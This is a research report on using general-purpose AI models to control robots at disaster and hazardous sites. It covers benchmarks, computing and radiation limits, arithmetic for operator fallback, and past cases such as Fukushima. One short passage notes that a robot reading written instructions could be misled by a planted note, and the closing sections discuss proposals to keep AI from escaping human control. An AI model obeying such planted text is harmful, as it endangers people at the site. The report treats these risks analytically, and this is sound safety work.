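Regulation has stopped or delayed particular machines. In 2010 Murphy described American rules as more restrictive than those elsewhere. In 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration did not approve a capsule that one XPRIZE finalist, Wildfire Quest, had designed to carry its suppressant. The team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags, then withdrew hours before its test, for reasons XPRIZE would not give. World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield* reports that proving secure networks was a large part of the off-site trial. Permission is likely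 to be harder to get for systems that behave less predictably, so more general software could make this obstacle worse.

Mobility remains the main limit in collapsed buildings. Robots with strong arms are too large for the gaps, and those that fit are too small to carry much. Software can help a robot place its feet or keep its balance, but it cannot make a bomb-disposal robot small enough to get through.

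Software is an obstacle too, though often because existing programs are not robust enough for emergencies. Lichtenfeld and colleagues admit that research software is less reliable than commercial products. They also point out that burnt and deformed objects rarely appear in the data used to train recognition software, so it will probably perform worse after a fire. General-purpose models are trained on far broader data and may perform better, but somebody would have to test them on burnt objects. The team is considering collecting pictures of such objects, and has already photographed a fire extinguisher, pliers and a door from the plant.

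## General-purpose models controlling robots in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose models learn about many objects first and about a particular robot later, if at all. People connect them to robots in two main ways. Some models output the robot's movements directly, and others plan the work while separate software controls the movements.

### How a vision-language-action model learns to move

Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. Such a model can tell a valve from a door handle, but it has seen little data on how to move a hand towards either. The developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, which combine camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's movements. According to Kawaharazuka and colleagues, Google's early model RT-1 was trained on 130,000 recordings covering 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started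 from a vision-language model and was trained on web material and robot recordings together. It worked well in new surroundings, and most later models have used the same approach. Finally, users train such a model further on demonstrations of their own task, because few can afford to train one from scratch.

The model still has to turn a picture and a sentence into a stream of movements. Early models generated movements piece by piece, the way a language model writes words, which was slow and not very precise. Many newer ones start from random numbers and refine them into a movement. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, explain the method for their model JADE. It predicts a "chunk" of 50 future robot positions at once. In training, the developers mix each recorded chunk A with random noise ε:

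A_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε

Here τ runs from 0, the clean recording, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference ε − A. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the model starts with noise and subtracts its predicted difference in small steps. If the right angle for a joint is 30 degrees and the random starting value is −10, the correct prediction is −40, and subtracting a tenth of it ten times brings the value to 30.

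JADE takes ten such steps. The robot carries out the first 25 positions in the chunk, takes new pictures and generates the next chunk. Those 25 positions would take half a second at 50 movements a second, the top rate Kawaharazuka and colleagues give for an earlier model, π0. The robot therefore acts on slightly old pictures. This delay does little harm when the robot is putting a box on a shelf, but more if rubble shifts under its hand.

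### Language models that plan and call ready-made skills

A language model can list sensible steps for cleaning up a spilled drink without any robot training, but the robot may be unable to do some of them. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) describes how a system called SayCan handles this problem. The robot has a set of ready-made skills, such as picking up a sponge. The language model rates how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second model estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the highest result.

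In a flooded basement, turning the valve might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success because a fallen pipe is in the way, giving a product of 0.06. Pushing the pipe aside might score 0.3 and 0.7, giving 0.21, so the robot would clear the pipe first. It could do this only if someone had already given it a skill for pushing pipes.

Newer planners also check whether a step has worked. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches a task and identifies the moment when something changes, such as when a cup is full. It was right 91.3 per cent of the time in Google's test, and its timing was off by about one second on average. A robot at a disaster site needs this kind of check because its gripper can close without grasping anything, but a one-second error could break the stem of a stiff valve. The model can also divide work between different robots, such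 as by having a wheeled machine pass an object to a humanoid.

A coding agent writes a program for the robot, runs it, looks at the result and rewrites the program, so it can create a skill that nobody supplied. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting was very good after five iterations. A bad painting wastes only a sheet of paper, but at the burnt German chemical plant, dropping the robot's tool once might have set off an explosion, so the team tied it to the robot.

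### The best results of November 2026

Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its newest vision-language-action model, on 10 November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). It has tested the model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that another model followed the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

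The 96 per cent is impressive for a humanoid with fingers, but the robots' reliability is hard to judge. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, for example, their true success rate could still be about 80 per cent. The task was also narrow, with known parts, known bins and a fixed goal, although the models were general.

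Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran a much more varied test. It had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. Artificial Analysis then scored it on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and different details such as the tune to play or the shelf to use.

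GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's successes were very uneven:

- It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of the 61.
- It succeeded in 21 of the 50 episodes that involved chess, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dish into a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee filter, or watering plants.
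- It never managed to load the washing machine. No other model got even one piece of laundry into the drum, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher all the models together placed five dishes.

The laundry failures probably came from the physical handling rather than from working out what to do, since people find laundry easier to understand than a chess problem. Cloth bends and snags, and the robot's hand has to reach inside the drum without hitting the rim. Hazardous sites contain many hoses, cables and pieces of torn insulation, which behave more like laundry than like abacus beads.

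General-purpose models have also made progress in tests on physical robots. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on an easier test with a real robot arm, and that Artificial Analysis was already preparing harder tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a more demanding test by the robotics company XDOF, in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each across six workstations, and people marked failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model could tie a knot in a rope and unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

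General-purpose models are still slow and expensive on the hardest robot tasks. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and uses $115 worth of model output. These figures evidently include failed attempts, because Playground calculates that the same model would need about 3 minutes and $12 per task if it succeeded nine times in ten, "purely by failing less". One attempt therefore takes roughly three minutes, and on average nine fail for each that succeeds. Repeated failures are tolerable on a workbench, but a robot at a damaged reactor may get only one attempt, and a failed one can leave it stuck in the only corridor.

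Playground expects the best system to reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, and about one in four at the slower pace of the previous two years. Two models released eight days apart account for much of the recent jump, so the faster trend rests on very little data, but XDOF's results support it, with success doubling in two months. The newest language models control robots better than their coding skill would predict, so Playground suspects that AI companies have started training them specifically for robots.

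### Unfamiliar scenes and objects on the floor

Gong and colleagues measured how much JADE's performance falls when the surroundings change. They trained it on demonstrations of 50 two-handed tasks in tidy simulated scenes, then tested it in tidy scenes and in randomised ones that were not in its training data. The table compares JADE with three older models on the same benchmark.

| Model | Success in tidy scenes | Success in unseen, randomised scenes |
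|---|---|---|
| ACT | 29.7% | 1.7% |
| RDT | 34.5% | 13.7% |
| π0 | 46.4% | 16.3% |
| JADE | 79.4% | 54.4% |

All four models did worse, although the tasks had not changed. The older vision-language-action models, RDT and π0, succeeded less than half as often as before, and JADE about a third less often. Gong and colleagues attribute part of JADE's improvement over the older models to its vision-language model, which, as well as processing the scene, receives the half-finished movement at every step and helps correct it. In many similar systems, a separate network does all the refining after the vision-language model has processed the scene once. JADE succeeded only 12.67 per cent of the time on a harder benchmark of 42 tasks, for which it had 3,500 demonstrations.

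A randomised simulation is still very different from a collapsed building, and even ordinary differences in where an object lies can greatly affect a robot's success. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the model that preceded Gemini Robotics 2.5. An Apollo humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3 per cent of attempts, from a table in 68.4 per cent and from the floor in only 45.7 per cent. Much of what a disaster robot needs to pick up is on the floor. With a different hand, the humanoid succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. A model that can open a valve may therefore be much less able to fit a new part to it.

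### What these tests leave unknown about hazardous sites

The robots in these tests worked in real or simulated homes, laboratories and factories. None had to work in smoke, on rubble or in strong radiation, or to use a glovebox, the sealed cabinet in which nuclear workers handle material through gloves fixed to the wall. The general-purpose models that other teams have brought closest to hazardous work mostly interpret images. PRONTO's model answered questions about casualties, and the one in Boston Dynamics' inspection software reads gauges. METI's reactor-floor project might use a vision-language-action model, but its mock-up tests are not due until fiscal 2027.

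So the figures of 96, 61 and 41 per cent cannot be applied to a wrecked plant, and they give little indication of which difficulty would impair a robot most. Smoke might make a model that relies on ordinary cameras fail but barely affect one that can use a laser or thermal camera. Thick gloves might prevent a robot hand from making the fine movements it has learned, with little effect on a clamp. Dust could make a valve unrecognisable, but an operator could solve that by pointing at it.

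A useful test would keep the robot and the task the same and change one condition at a time. A robot could turn the same valve in clean air, in smoke, on loose ground and during the 30-second blackouts that DARPA used in 2015. A teleoperated robot and a hand-programmed one should attempt it too, because a model that succeeds half the time in smoke may still be the best choice if the operator cannot see either. Testers would also need to count how often someone had to go in to rescue the robot, which a success rate does not show.

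### Computing, delay, radiation, data and confident errors

A large model may not fit on the robot. Khan and colleagues list GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, at 2.2 billion parameters and PaLM-E, an earlier Google model, at 562 billion. At two bytes per parameter, GR00T N1 needs about 4.4 gigabytes of memory, which a robot can carry, and PaLM-E needs about 1.1 terabytes, which requires a rack of processors. The robot would have to reach a model that size over a communications link, which a disaster can cut.

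Rescuers can avoid the internet by bringing a server to the edge of the site, but the signal would still have to get through the last few hundred metres of concrete, where the first Quince was lost. It is better to put a small model on the robot, as PRONTO did in 2025, and use the large one only while there is a connection. When the link drops, simple rules can stop the robot or send it back, as they did for CERBERUS underground. A chunk of prepared movements would help for only about a second.

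Delay is a problem even with a good link, because language models take time to respond. One remedy is to have a slow model make the plan while a fast one controls the robot's movements, which is roughly how the robots at Mercedes worked. Another is to choose jobs where time matters less. The arm at Fukushima's unit 2 will spend months on work that took years to prepare, so a three-minute delay before each step would hardly be noticeable. But a casualty with severe bleeding may have only five minutes. Isola suspects that developers will overcome both the delay and the lower reliability of language models.

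Radiation damages chips whatever software they run, but general models need more powerful computers. Shielding the computer adds a lot of weight. About two centimetres of lead will stop roughly nine-tenths of the gamma rays from caesium-137, a common contaminant after reactor accidents. A lead box that thick, with space inside for a 20-centimetre cube of electronics, would weigh more than 60 kilograms, while a whole PackBot weighs 40. Leaving the computer outside the radiation and running a cable to the robot is usually more practical, but then the robot depends on the cable. The cameras have to go in either way, and Asama's tests showed how soon those can fail. In rooms like those that Spot already surveys at Fukushima, the dose is low enough that an unshielded computer might last a long time.

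Training data from disasters is scarce because it is too dangerous to demonstrate a task hundreds of times near hazards such as a leaking gas tank. Kawaharazuka and colleagues note that demonstrations are expensive to record even in ordinary conditions, and more so if the recordings include touch or sound. Recordings from one type of robot also transfer poorly to another, so humanoid demonstrations may be of little use to a tracked robot with one arm.

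Several methods could partly meet the need for training data. Teams can record demonstrations in mock-ups, and METI's contractors plan to train in a virtual copy of the real floor. Google uses Gemini 4 Argon, one of its general models, to turn real scenes into simulated training data and to analyse failures, according to Gasgoo. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe a method that learns from ordinary video with no record of the robot's commands. Bomb squads and nuclear crews have teleoperated robots through relevant tasks at real hazardous sites for decades, and such missions could also provide training data if the operators saved their commands along with the camera images.

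More demonstrations can replace sensors too. The roboticist in Scientific American's interview was surprised to learn that the robots at Physical Intelligence, which develops such models, insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras, with no force sensing. This makes the robots cheaper and simpler, but poorly suited to smoke or muddy water, where touch might be the only sense a robot can still use.

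The hardest problem is that a model can be wrong in an unfamiliar scene without giving any sign of it. Psiris and colleagues list unforeseen failures, and the difficulty of diagnosing them, among the main risks of general models in robotics. A model trained on images of thousands of intact pipes may describe a melted one as intact. Narrow software can fail this way too, and PRONTO's pulse network did when it kept reporting a normal heart rate. But a general model always has some plausible answer, even for things far outside its training, whereas a valve detector is more likely to find no valve.

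An operator can catch some of these errors by looking at the same image, but not when the image is misleading. It is safer to add checks that do not depend on recognising anything, such as WPI-CMU's automatic stop. The flowmeter at the chemical plant would also have revealed a confident mistake about the valve.

Language is another source of error. One of XDOF's tasks was to find and follow an instruction on a red sticky note. A robot that can do this can also obey a warning sign, but someone could mislead it with a note. Google has published a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The test used prompts rather than notes left in a building, and it does not cover misconduct that an agent starts by itself.

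### Japan's national model and the US Army's competition

Some governments already plan to rely on general models for dangerous work. Japan intends to develop a national foundation model for robots through a project involving Noetra and the public research institute AIST. The US Army is holding a humanoid robot competition in 2026.

The evidence so far supports part of what these plans assume. A national model could give every Japanese robot builder the first stages of training, which are the most expensive and the least specific to any site. For the last stage, someone who knows reactor buildings would still have to demonstrate the work or build a simulation in which the robot can practise it. The model would also have to run on whatever computer the robot can carry, which favours small models over the top-ranked ones.

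An army that relies on humanoids needs their bodies to work as well as their models. A humanoid can in principle use the doors, ladders and tools that soldiers use, but in 2015 the Atlas robots could drive only a modified car. DARPA's contest included a surprise task, which is a good precedent. If competitors know every task in advance, a victory will show little about generality, because a team could train a general model narrowly for those tasks.

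### Better perception and movement, or an agent that chooses the steps?

So far, general models have mostly added perception and movement. At Mercedes, people set the goal and the production line determined the order of the brackets, while the models recognised a bracket at any angle in a heap and controlled the grasp. These abilities would already be valuable at a hazardous site. If a model could find a valve or a door handle without an operator marking it, and adapt the grip by itself, the operator could work faster and over a worse communications link while still deciding what the robot touches.

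Two of XDOF's tasks show some of what an agent adds by choosing the steps. In one, the robot has to get an out-of-reach toy by pulling the towel it lies on, and in the other it has to look for a marker pen hidden by another object. Both call for the kind of improvisation that WPI-CMU and MIT needed when a forearm broke and the drill required two hands. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than earlier models on both tasks, so this kind of improvisation is now possible, at least on a table.

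Agents can also do some of the work of the engineers who prepare a robot. In Artificial Analysis' test, the models wrote their own programs after five practice episodes and reused them in new rooms. An agent could do what a human expert does with Calvert's editor, working in a simulated copy of the site while the real robot is in transit. That would shorten at least the software part of the kind of delay that kept robots out of Fukushima's reactor buildings. People could also inspect and test the program before it ran anywhere dangerous, without giving the agent control of the robot during the mission.

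Choosing the right steps matters less if the robot can't carry them out. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that others had trained. The November models are probably better at direct control. Even so, the laundry results show that an agent can choose the right steps and still fail to put a sock in the drum.

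An agent that supervises a trained controller does the job of a human operator in supervised autonomy. None of these tests gave a person the same controller and cameras, so they do not show whether the agent or the person would do better. A person already has the judgement and needs no server, but can help only while the link works. The agent's advantage would be greatest when the link is down and nobody can help, as with the CERBERUS robot that stayed trapped behind an obstacle. But a robot without a link can use only the model on board, and the strongest agents are too large to run there. For now, a small on-board model with a few well-chosen rules is the more realistic way to free such a robot.

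## The cases compared: how much generality the work needed, and who supplied it

The value of an on-board model depends on how often robots at hazardous sites run into problems when nobody can intervene, and on whether better software would solve those problems. The table compares the main cases on points relevant to both questions.

| Case and task | Time to prepare | How well the site was known | Link to the operator | What supplied the generality | Main cause of failure |
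|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011: survey buildings, clear rubble | Weeks | Layout known, damage unknown | Cable or short-range radio | Operators | Late arrival, snagged cables, blocked stairs |
| Fukushima, 2017–2026: inspect and sample melted fuel | Years | Poorly, until probes went in | Cable, with crews near the hatch | Engineers in advance, operators on the day | Hardware faults, unexpected deposits |
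| Robotics Challenge, 2015: eight known tasks | Years | Well; teams practised on replicas | Slow link steady, fast link intermittent | Operators | Operator error |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2021: find objects | About three years | Not at all | Lost for minutes at a time | Exploration software, with one supervisor | Robots fell or got trapped |
| Triage Challenge, 2023–2026: find and assess casualties | Up to three years | Type of scene only | Local network, no internet | Detectors, small general-purpose models, drivers | Signs that sensors could not pick up |
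| Hurricane Ian, 2022: survey damage by drone | Crews trained in advance | Well, apart from the damage | Radio in open air | Pilots | Errors in handling data |
| German chemical plant, 2024: open a valve | Short, with a rehearsal | Recent photographs, a guide from the plant | Steady radio, basic video only | Operators and locksmiths | None; the robot opened the valve |
| Bomb disposal: examine and disable a device | Crews always on call | Device unknown | Cable or radio over a short distance | Operators | Explosions |
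| Inspection rounds with Spot: take readings | Under an hour | Mapped in advance | Not needed during the round | Little needed | Software that needed restarting |

People supplied most of the generality in six of the nine rows. Gill Pratt reassured anyone afraid of the robots at the Robotics Challenge that they were looking at "a puppet" (Michigan Public, 2015). Robin Murphy's group first assumed that its rescue robots would be autonomous. According to Uncrewed Systems, the group concluded that people and robots have to work together because disasters vary so much.

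Missing software skills hardly appear in the last column because an operator usually made up for them before they could end the mission. This made the robots dependent on their link to the operator. At the German chemical plant, Lichtenfeld and colleagues report, the team had to put two radio repeaters on nearby roofs before anyone could drive the robot from a safe distance.

The Subterranean Challenge was the only case in which robots regularly worked out of contact at an unfamiliar site, and their task was to search, not to handle objects. No robot in the table performed an unfamiliar manipulation task at short notice without a communications link.

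### The arithmetic of an eight-step mission

A simple model shows why the link matters so much. Suppose a mission has eight steps, such as opening a door or climbing a flight of stairs, and fails if any step fails. Let c be the chance that the robot's software completes a step by itself (its coverage), r the share of the software's failures that an operator can put right, and k the number of steps during which the link works. If the steps are independent of one another, then:

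chance of success = [c + (1 − c)r]^k × c^(8 − k)

If the robot has a probability c of 0.9 of completing each of the eight steps on its own, it completes the mission 43 per cent of the time without an operator. If an operator rescues 80 per cent of the failures, each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the mission succeeds 85 per cent of the time. If the link to the operator is down for four of the eight steps, mission success falls to about 61 per cent.

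These numbers are illustrative, but a rescue rate of 80 per cent is plausible. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* reports that team MARBLE's supervisor took manual control of a robot five times in an hour during the Subterranean final, and failed once, when trying to drive the robot down some stairs while the connection kept dropping. Another time, the supervisor drove a robot through fog, which eventually led to six more points, a third of the team's total.

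The model also fits Robinson and colleagues' finding that an operator added little in routine conditions. If software handles 99 per cent of steps, an operator raises the chance of success only from 92 to 98 per cent.

The three ways to improve on 61 per cent are wider coverage, better operator fallback and better links. The next table shows the effect of halving each weakness separately.

| Change | Mission success |
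|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Software fails on 5% of steps instead of 10% | 78% |
| Link is dead for two steps instead of four | 72% |
| Operator cannot rescue 10% of failures instead of 20% | 63% |

Wider coverage helps most because it works with or without a link. Even a perfect operator would raise the success rate only to 66 per cent. If the link held throughout, halving either the software's failures or the operator's would raise success from 85 to 92 per cent.

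A general-purpose model would mainly widen coverage, but it could also stand in for the operator when the link is down. If an on-board model recovered from 40 per cent of failures, half the operator's rate, during the four steps without a link, success would rise from 61 to 72 per cent. Restoring the link for two of those steps would give the same gain. The model would do little to improve the link itself, beyond reducing how much data the robot has to send.

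However, a model that can intervene can also spoil a step that was going well. Since nine steps in ten go well, it has many more opportunities to do harm than good. If the on-board model spoiled one good step in 50, success would drop from 72 to 67 per cent. If it spoiled more than about one in 22, the robot would succeed more often without it. Operators can also spoil steps that are going well, as Atkeson and colleagues found at the Robotics Challenge.

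The formula leaves out hardware failures. If the robot has a one-in-five chance of breaking down during the mission, its chance of success cannot exceed 80 per cent, even with perfect software and a perfect operator. The model is therefore of little use for understanding the arm at Fukushima's unit 2, where most of the known setbacks were in the hardware.

### Why real steps are not independent

One software fault can affect many steps. In an earlier round of the Subterranean Challenge, a bug repeatedly triggered the return-home command on one of CERBERUS's walking robots when it should have been exploring. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that the supervisor had to steer the robot more and more after about 38 minutes, and gave up on autonomous exploration after 54.

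When failures cluster like this, the robot completes more missions on average but far fewer at the harder sites. Suppose the software handles 98 per cent of steps at half of all sites and 82 per cent at the other half, so coverage still averages 90 per cent. Without an operator, the robot would complete 53 per cent of its missions instead of 43, but only 20 per cent of those at the harder sites. A fire service that tested it at an easy site would greatly overestimate how well it performs at the harder ones.

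Links also tend to fail where the work is hardest, deep inside a building or tunnel. Suppose the software always completes the four steps near the entrance, where the link works, but completes each of the four deeper steps only 80 per cent of the time. Coverage again averages 90 per cent, but success falls from 61 to 41 per cent. Smoke can have a similar effect by making the software fail while also hiding the scene from the operator.

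Operators perform worse as an emergency goes on. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes a drone team at the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii that had to fly a routine mapping mission three times in one night because the first two flights did not record the images correctly. Murphy presumes that someone made a set-up mistake, and the only change from the previous two days was that the team was short of sleep. A rescue rate measured in a rehearsal may therefore be too high for a tired team days into a disaster.

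The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that any failed step ends the mission. A team of robots can lose a member and continue, as CSIRO's did in Louisville.

### Sorting tasks by preparation time and novelty

The time available to prepare and the novelty of the task together predict fairly well what kind of system has worked. An emergency does not always make the task new. Murphy separates changes to the robot, its mission and its surroundings from changes to the crew and their working conditions. At Fukushima, opening a door and looking around inside was ordinary work for a bomb-disposal robot, even though the building was unusual. The T-Hawk, a small aircraft normally used to track vehicles in the desert, had the new mission of inspecting reactor buildings.

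Purpose-built machines suit tasks that are known in advance and allow years of preparation. In *Robots Technology for Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Stations*, Arai (2019) shows that crews began with general-purpose machines bought off the shelf, then adapted existing robots, and later used new ones built for a single purpose, as they became less uncertain about the site and the work. Arai, then a vice president of IRID, argues that improving either reliability or flexibility often makes the other worse, and recommends starting with a simple machine and improving the two in turn.

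Purpose-built machines can also arrive late. JAEA warns that one-off manufacturing may miss the development schedule, and would prefer a set of technologies that engineers can combine for each job. Experience at Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, supports this approach. According to Arai, the successful robots there were compact, simple and easy to modify, and shared a common mobile base, while a large robot with many functions was never used. Modular hardware can therefore supply some generality without changing the software.

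The Subterranean Challenge showed that narrow autonomy suits search with a fixed goal, even at a site that nobody has seen. Unplanned manipulation within hours has worked when the operator had a link to the robot, as at the chemical plant. Narrow systems have their weakest record when they must do such work without a link, with no clear success in any of the cases. One reason may be that failures compound over many steps. If software has a 60 per cent chance of handling each step of an unfamiliar job, it will complete eight steps less than 2 per cent of the time. An operator who can rescue 80 per cent of the failures raises that to about 51 per cent.

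General-purpose models can help most here, so a rule against them could also do the most harm, but they would need to be very reliable. Even if a model raised coverage from 60 to 80 per cent, a robot would complete only 17 per cent of such missions without a link. In XDOF's workbench tests, the best model of November 2026 succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts.

People can sometimes remove steps from the mission instead. The German team chose a robot light enough to carry upstairs, so it didn't have to climb a difficult staircase. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, cutting a mission from eight steps to four raises the chance that the whole mission succeeds from 43 to 66 per cent.

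### The tasks that nobody gave to a robot

The strongest objection to this comparison is that it includes only tasks for which somebody thought a robot might be usable, so it would miss other tasks where a more general machine would have been valuable. *Athena* (2026), which presents a tracked rescue robot, gives this objection some support. It describes responders using robots for work that is very dangerous but not time-critical, such as bomb disposal or inspecting buildings that may collapse.

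Responders also have good reason not to use new machines. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology that it is normally unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because it could make things worse. Murphy made an exception for a robot that had to go down a 22-centimetre-wide borehole at the Crandall Canyon mine, because the manufacturer had only combined existing technology in a new way. An equally cautious responder would probably refuse a general-purpose agent until it had a track record, which it could get only by being used.

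The venting at Fukushima on 12 March 2011 is the clearest case of an urgent job that no robot could do, but other urgent work at the plant needed much less generality. After the accident, the most pressing task was cooling the reactors and the spent fuel pools. Asama describes how crews injected water at unit 4 with mobile concrete pumps from 22 March, and modified other pumps for remote control. A camera and a light on the tip of the boom showed the operators where the tip was. A machine made for building sites could do the job because it had the right reach and a person aimed it.

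Researchers have also asked responders what they want from robots, at three workshops with members of 20 American search and rescue task forces and the National Guard (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005, *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards*). The responders ranked reconnaissance and the first search for victims highest, and these are also the jobs robots have done most. But the 13 kinds of robot they considered included some that could break through walls or temporarily prop up a confined space, and no robot in the table did either.

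The workshops produced 103 requirements. The 21 that applied to the most kinds of robot included short training, low weight, quick set-up and easy field maintenance. Selecting requirements this way favours things every robot needs, so the result is weak evidence that responders cared less about intelligence. The list of 13 kinds of robot may also have limited what responders thought to ask for, because it came largely from earlier robotics programmes, including DARPA's. *SSRR 2013 Community Driven Roadmap* (2013) let its respondents add their own scenarios, and they proposed urban fires and emergency medical rescue of survivors.

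Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues interviewed seven rescue experts for *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*. An Italian fire chief wanted robots that could inspect a wet, dusty or smoky place and report back by themselves. A volunteer with the Swiss aid agency wanted maps of building interiors within minutes, and robots that could get through gaps of about 10 by 10 centimetres better than a dog can. A Dutch firefighter preferred semi-autonomous robots to full manual control but still wanted a person to guide them.

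Most of the jobs these robots still cannot do require a different body before different software. An AI model cannot make a robot fit through a ten-centimetre gap or give it the strength to prop up a ceiling. No rescue robot in the record has the strength and dexterity to free a deeply trapped person. The market is another obstacle. In an interview in *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* (Demaitre, 2021), Murphy put the minimum price of a ground robot for emergencies at $100,000 to $150,000, compared with $1,000 to $3,000 for a useful drone.

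Interpreting the scene is different because the shortage there is in software. *A Taxonomy of Semantic Information in Robot Assisted Disaster Response* notes that a human expert watching the robot's video still does most of this work. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about software that could identify objects, hazards and their relationships. The responders gave it 3.9 out of 5 for helping to predict or limit unforeseen emergencies. On average, they wanted it to be right about 75 per cent of the time before they would trust it. In the Triage Challenge, PRONTO's best methods exceeded that figure for eyes and head wounds but reached only about 50 per cent for severe bleeding.

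The contests provide a partial check on the bias, because DARPA did not choose only tasks that robots could already do. Pratt says the agency consulted first responders, picked tasks that might have been useful in the first days at Fukushima, and expected many failures. But by the Finals, DARPA had replaced the original steep ladder climb with stairs and dropped the task of connecting a fire hose. The teams also knew most of the tasks in advance, so the contest tested difficult work much more than unforeseen work.

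The objection is therefore strongest for interpreting scenes and for manipulation when the robot is out of contact, and much weaker for heavy rescue work. Responders' stated wishes cannot settle it, since people seldom ask for a capability they have never seen. In 2021 Murphy told Demaitre that tasks in the initial response almost always require teleoperation, and that responders do not want full autonomy there, "if ever". They want to see the site for themselves in real time, and even a very capable agent would not replace that. But general-purpose models could not yet do much with a robot then, and some responders might now answer differently.

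Incident commanders could provide better evidence by recording each dangerous job they wanted done but did not give to a robot, and the reason. The reason might be that no robot was on site, the robot would not fit, it had no communications link, or its software could not do the work. Murphy's count of disaster deployments covers only robots that responders used, so it cannot show how often each reason applied.

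## Proposals to limit general-purpose agents, tested against the record

The best-known proposals for limiting general-purpose agents barely mention disaster robots. They mainly address the risk that AI could escape human control, and most would restrict the kinds of system developers build, regardless of where those systems are used. Their effect on hazardous work depends on which robots they would still allow.

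### Four proposals and the robots they would allow

The mildest proposal is the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a wide range of services, whereas other writers describe a single agent with goals. Such a service, as defined on the forum LessWrong, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Turning a marked valve by 45 degrees within ten minutes and then stopping would qualify, but keeping a plant safe indefinitely would not. The system as a whole is general because it can keep developing new services, much as an expert with Calvert's editor can add new behaviours to a humanoid.

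Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services framework is more a forecast than a proposal to restrict agents. Drexler (2019) calls the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, he treats agents as one class of product that such a system could offer.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes legal limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the most acute risks arise when a system combines high autonomy, broad generality and high capability. Developers of such a system would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can show that they were careless. Developers of systems that lack one of the three properties could claim ordinary liability. Aguirre's example is the self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow and would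 stay under its existing regulation. Governments would also cap computing power, initially at 10²⁷ total operations contributing to any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second.

Most hazardous-environment robots would fall outside the strictest of these rules. CERBERUS's walking robots were autonomous but narrow, while a vision-language-action model that grips whichever valve an operator marks is general but has little autonomy. Even a small on-board agent that frees a robot when the link fails would probably count as weak, because a computer that fits on a robot performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of the cap. A robot would be most likely to meet all three conditions if the strongest models made its decisions over a good link.

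Aguirre further argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that AI tools that act by themselves need a guarantee limiting what they can do, expressed as a probability with a reason to believe it. That would be a demanding standard for robots. The inspection robot at JET needed help about once every three working hours, but that rate was measured in one building and does not guarantee similar performance in another.

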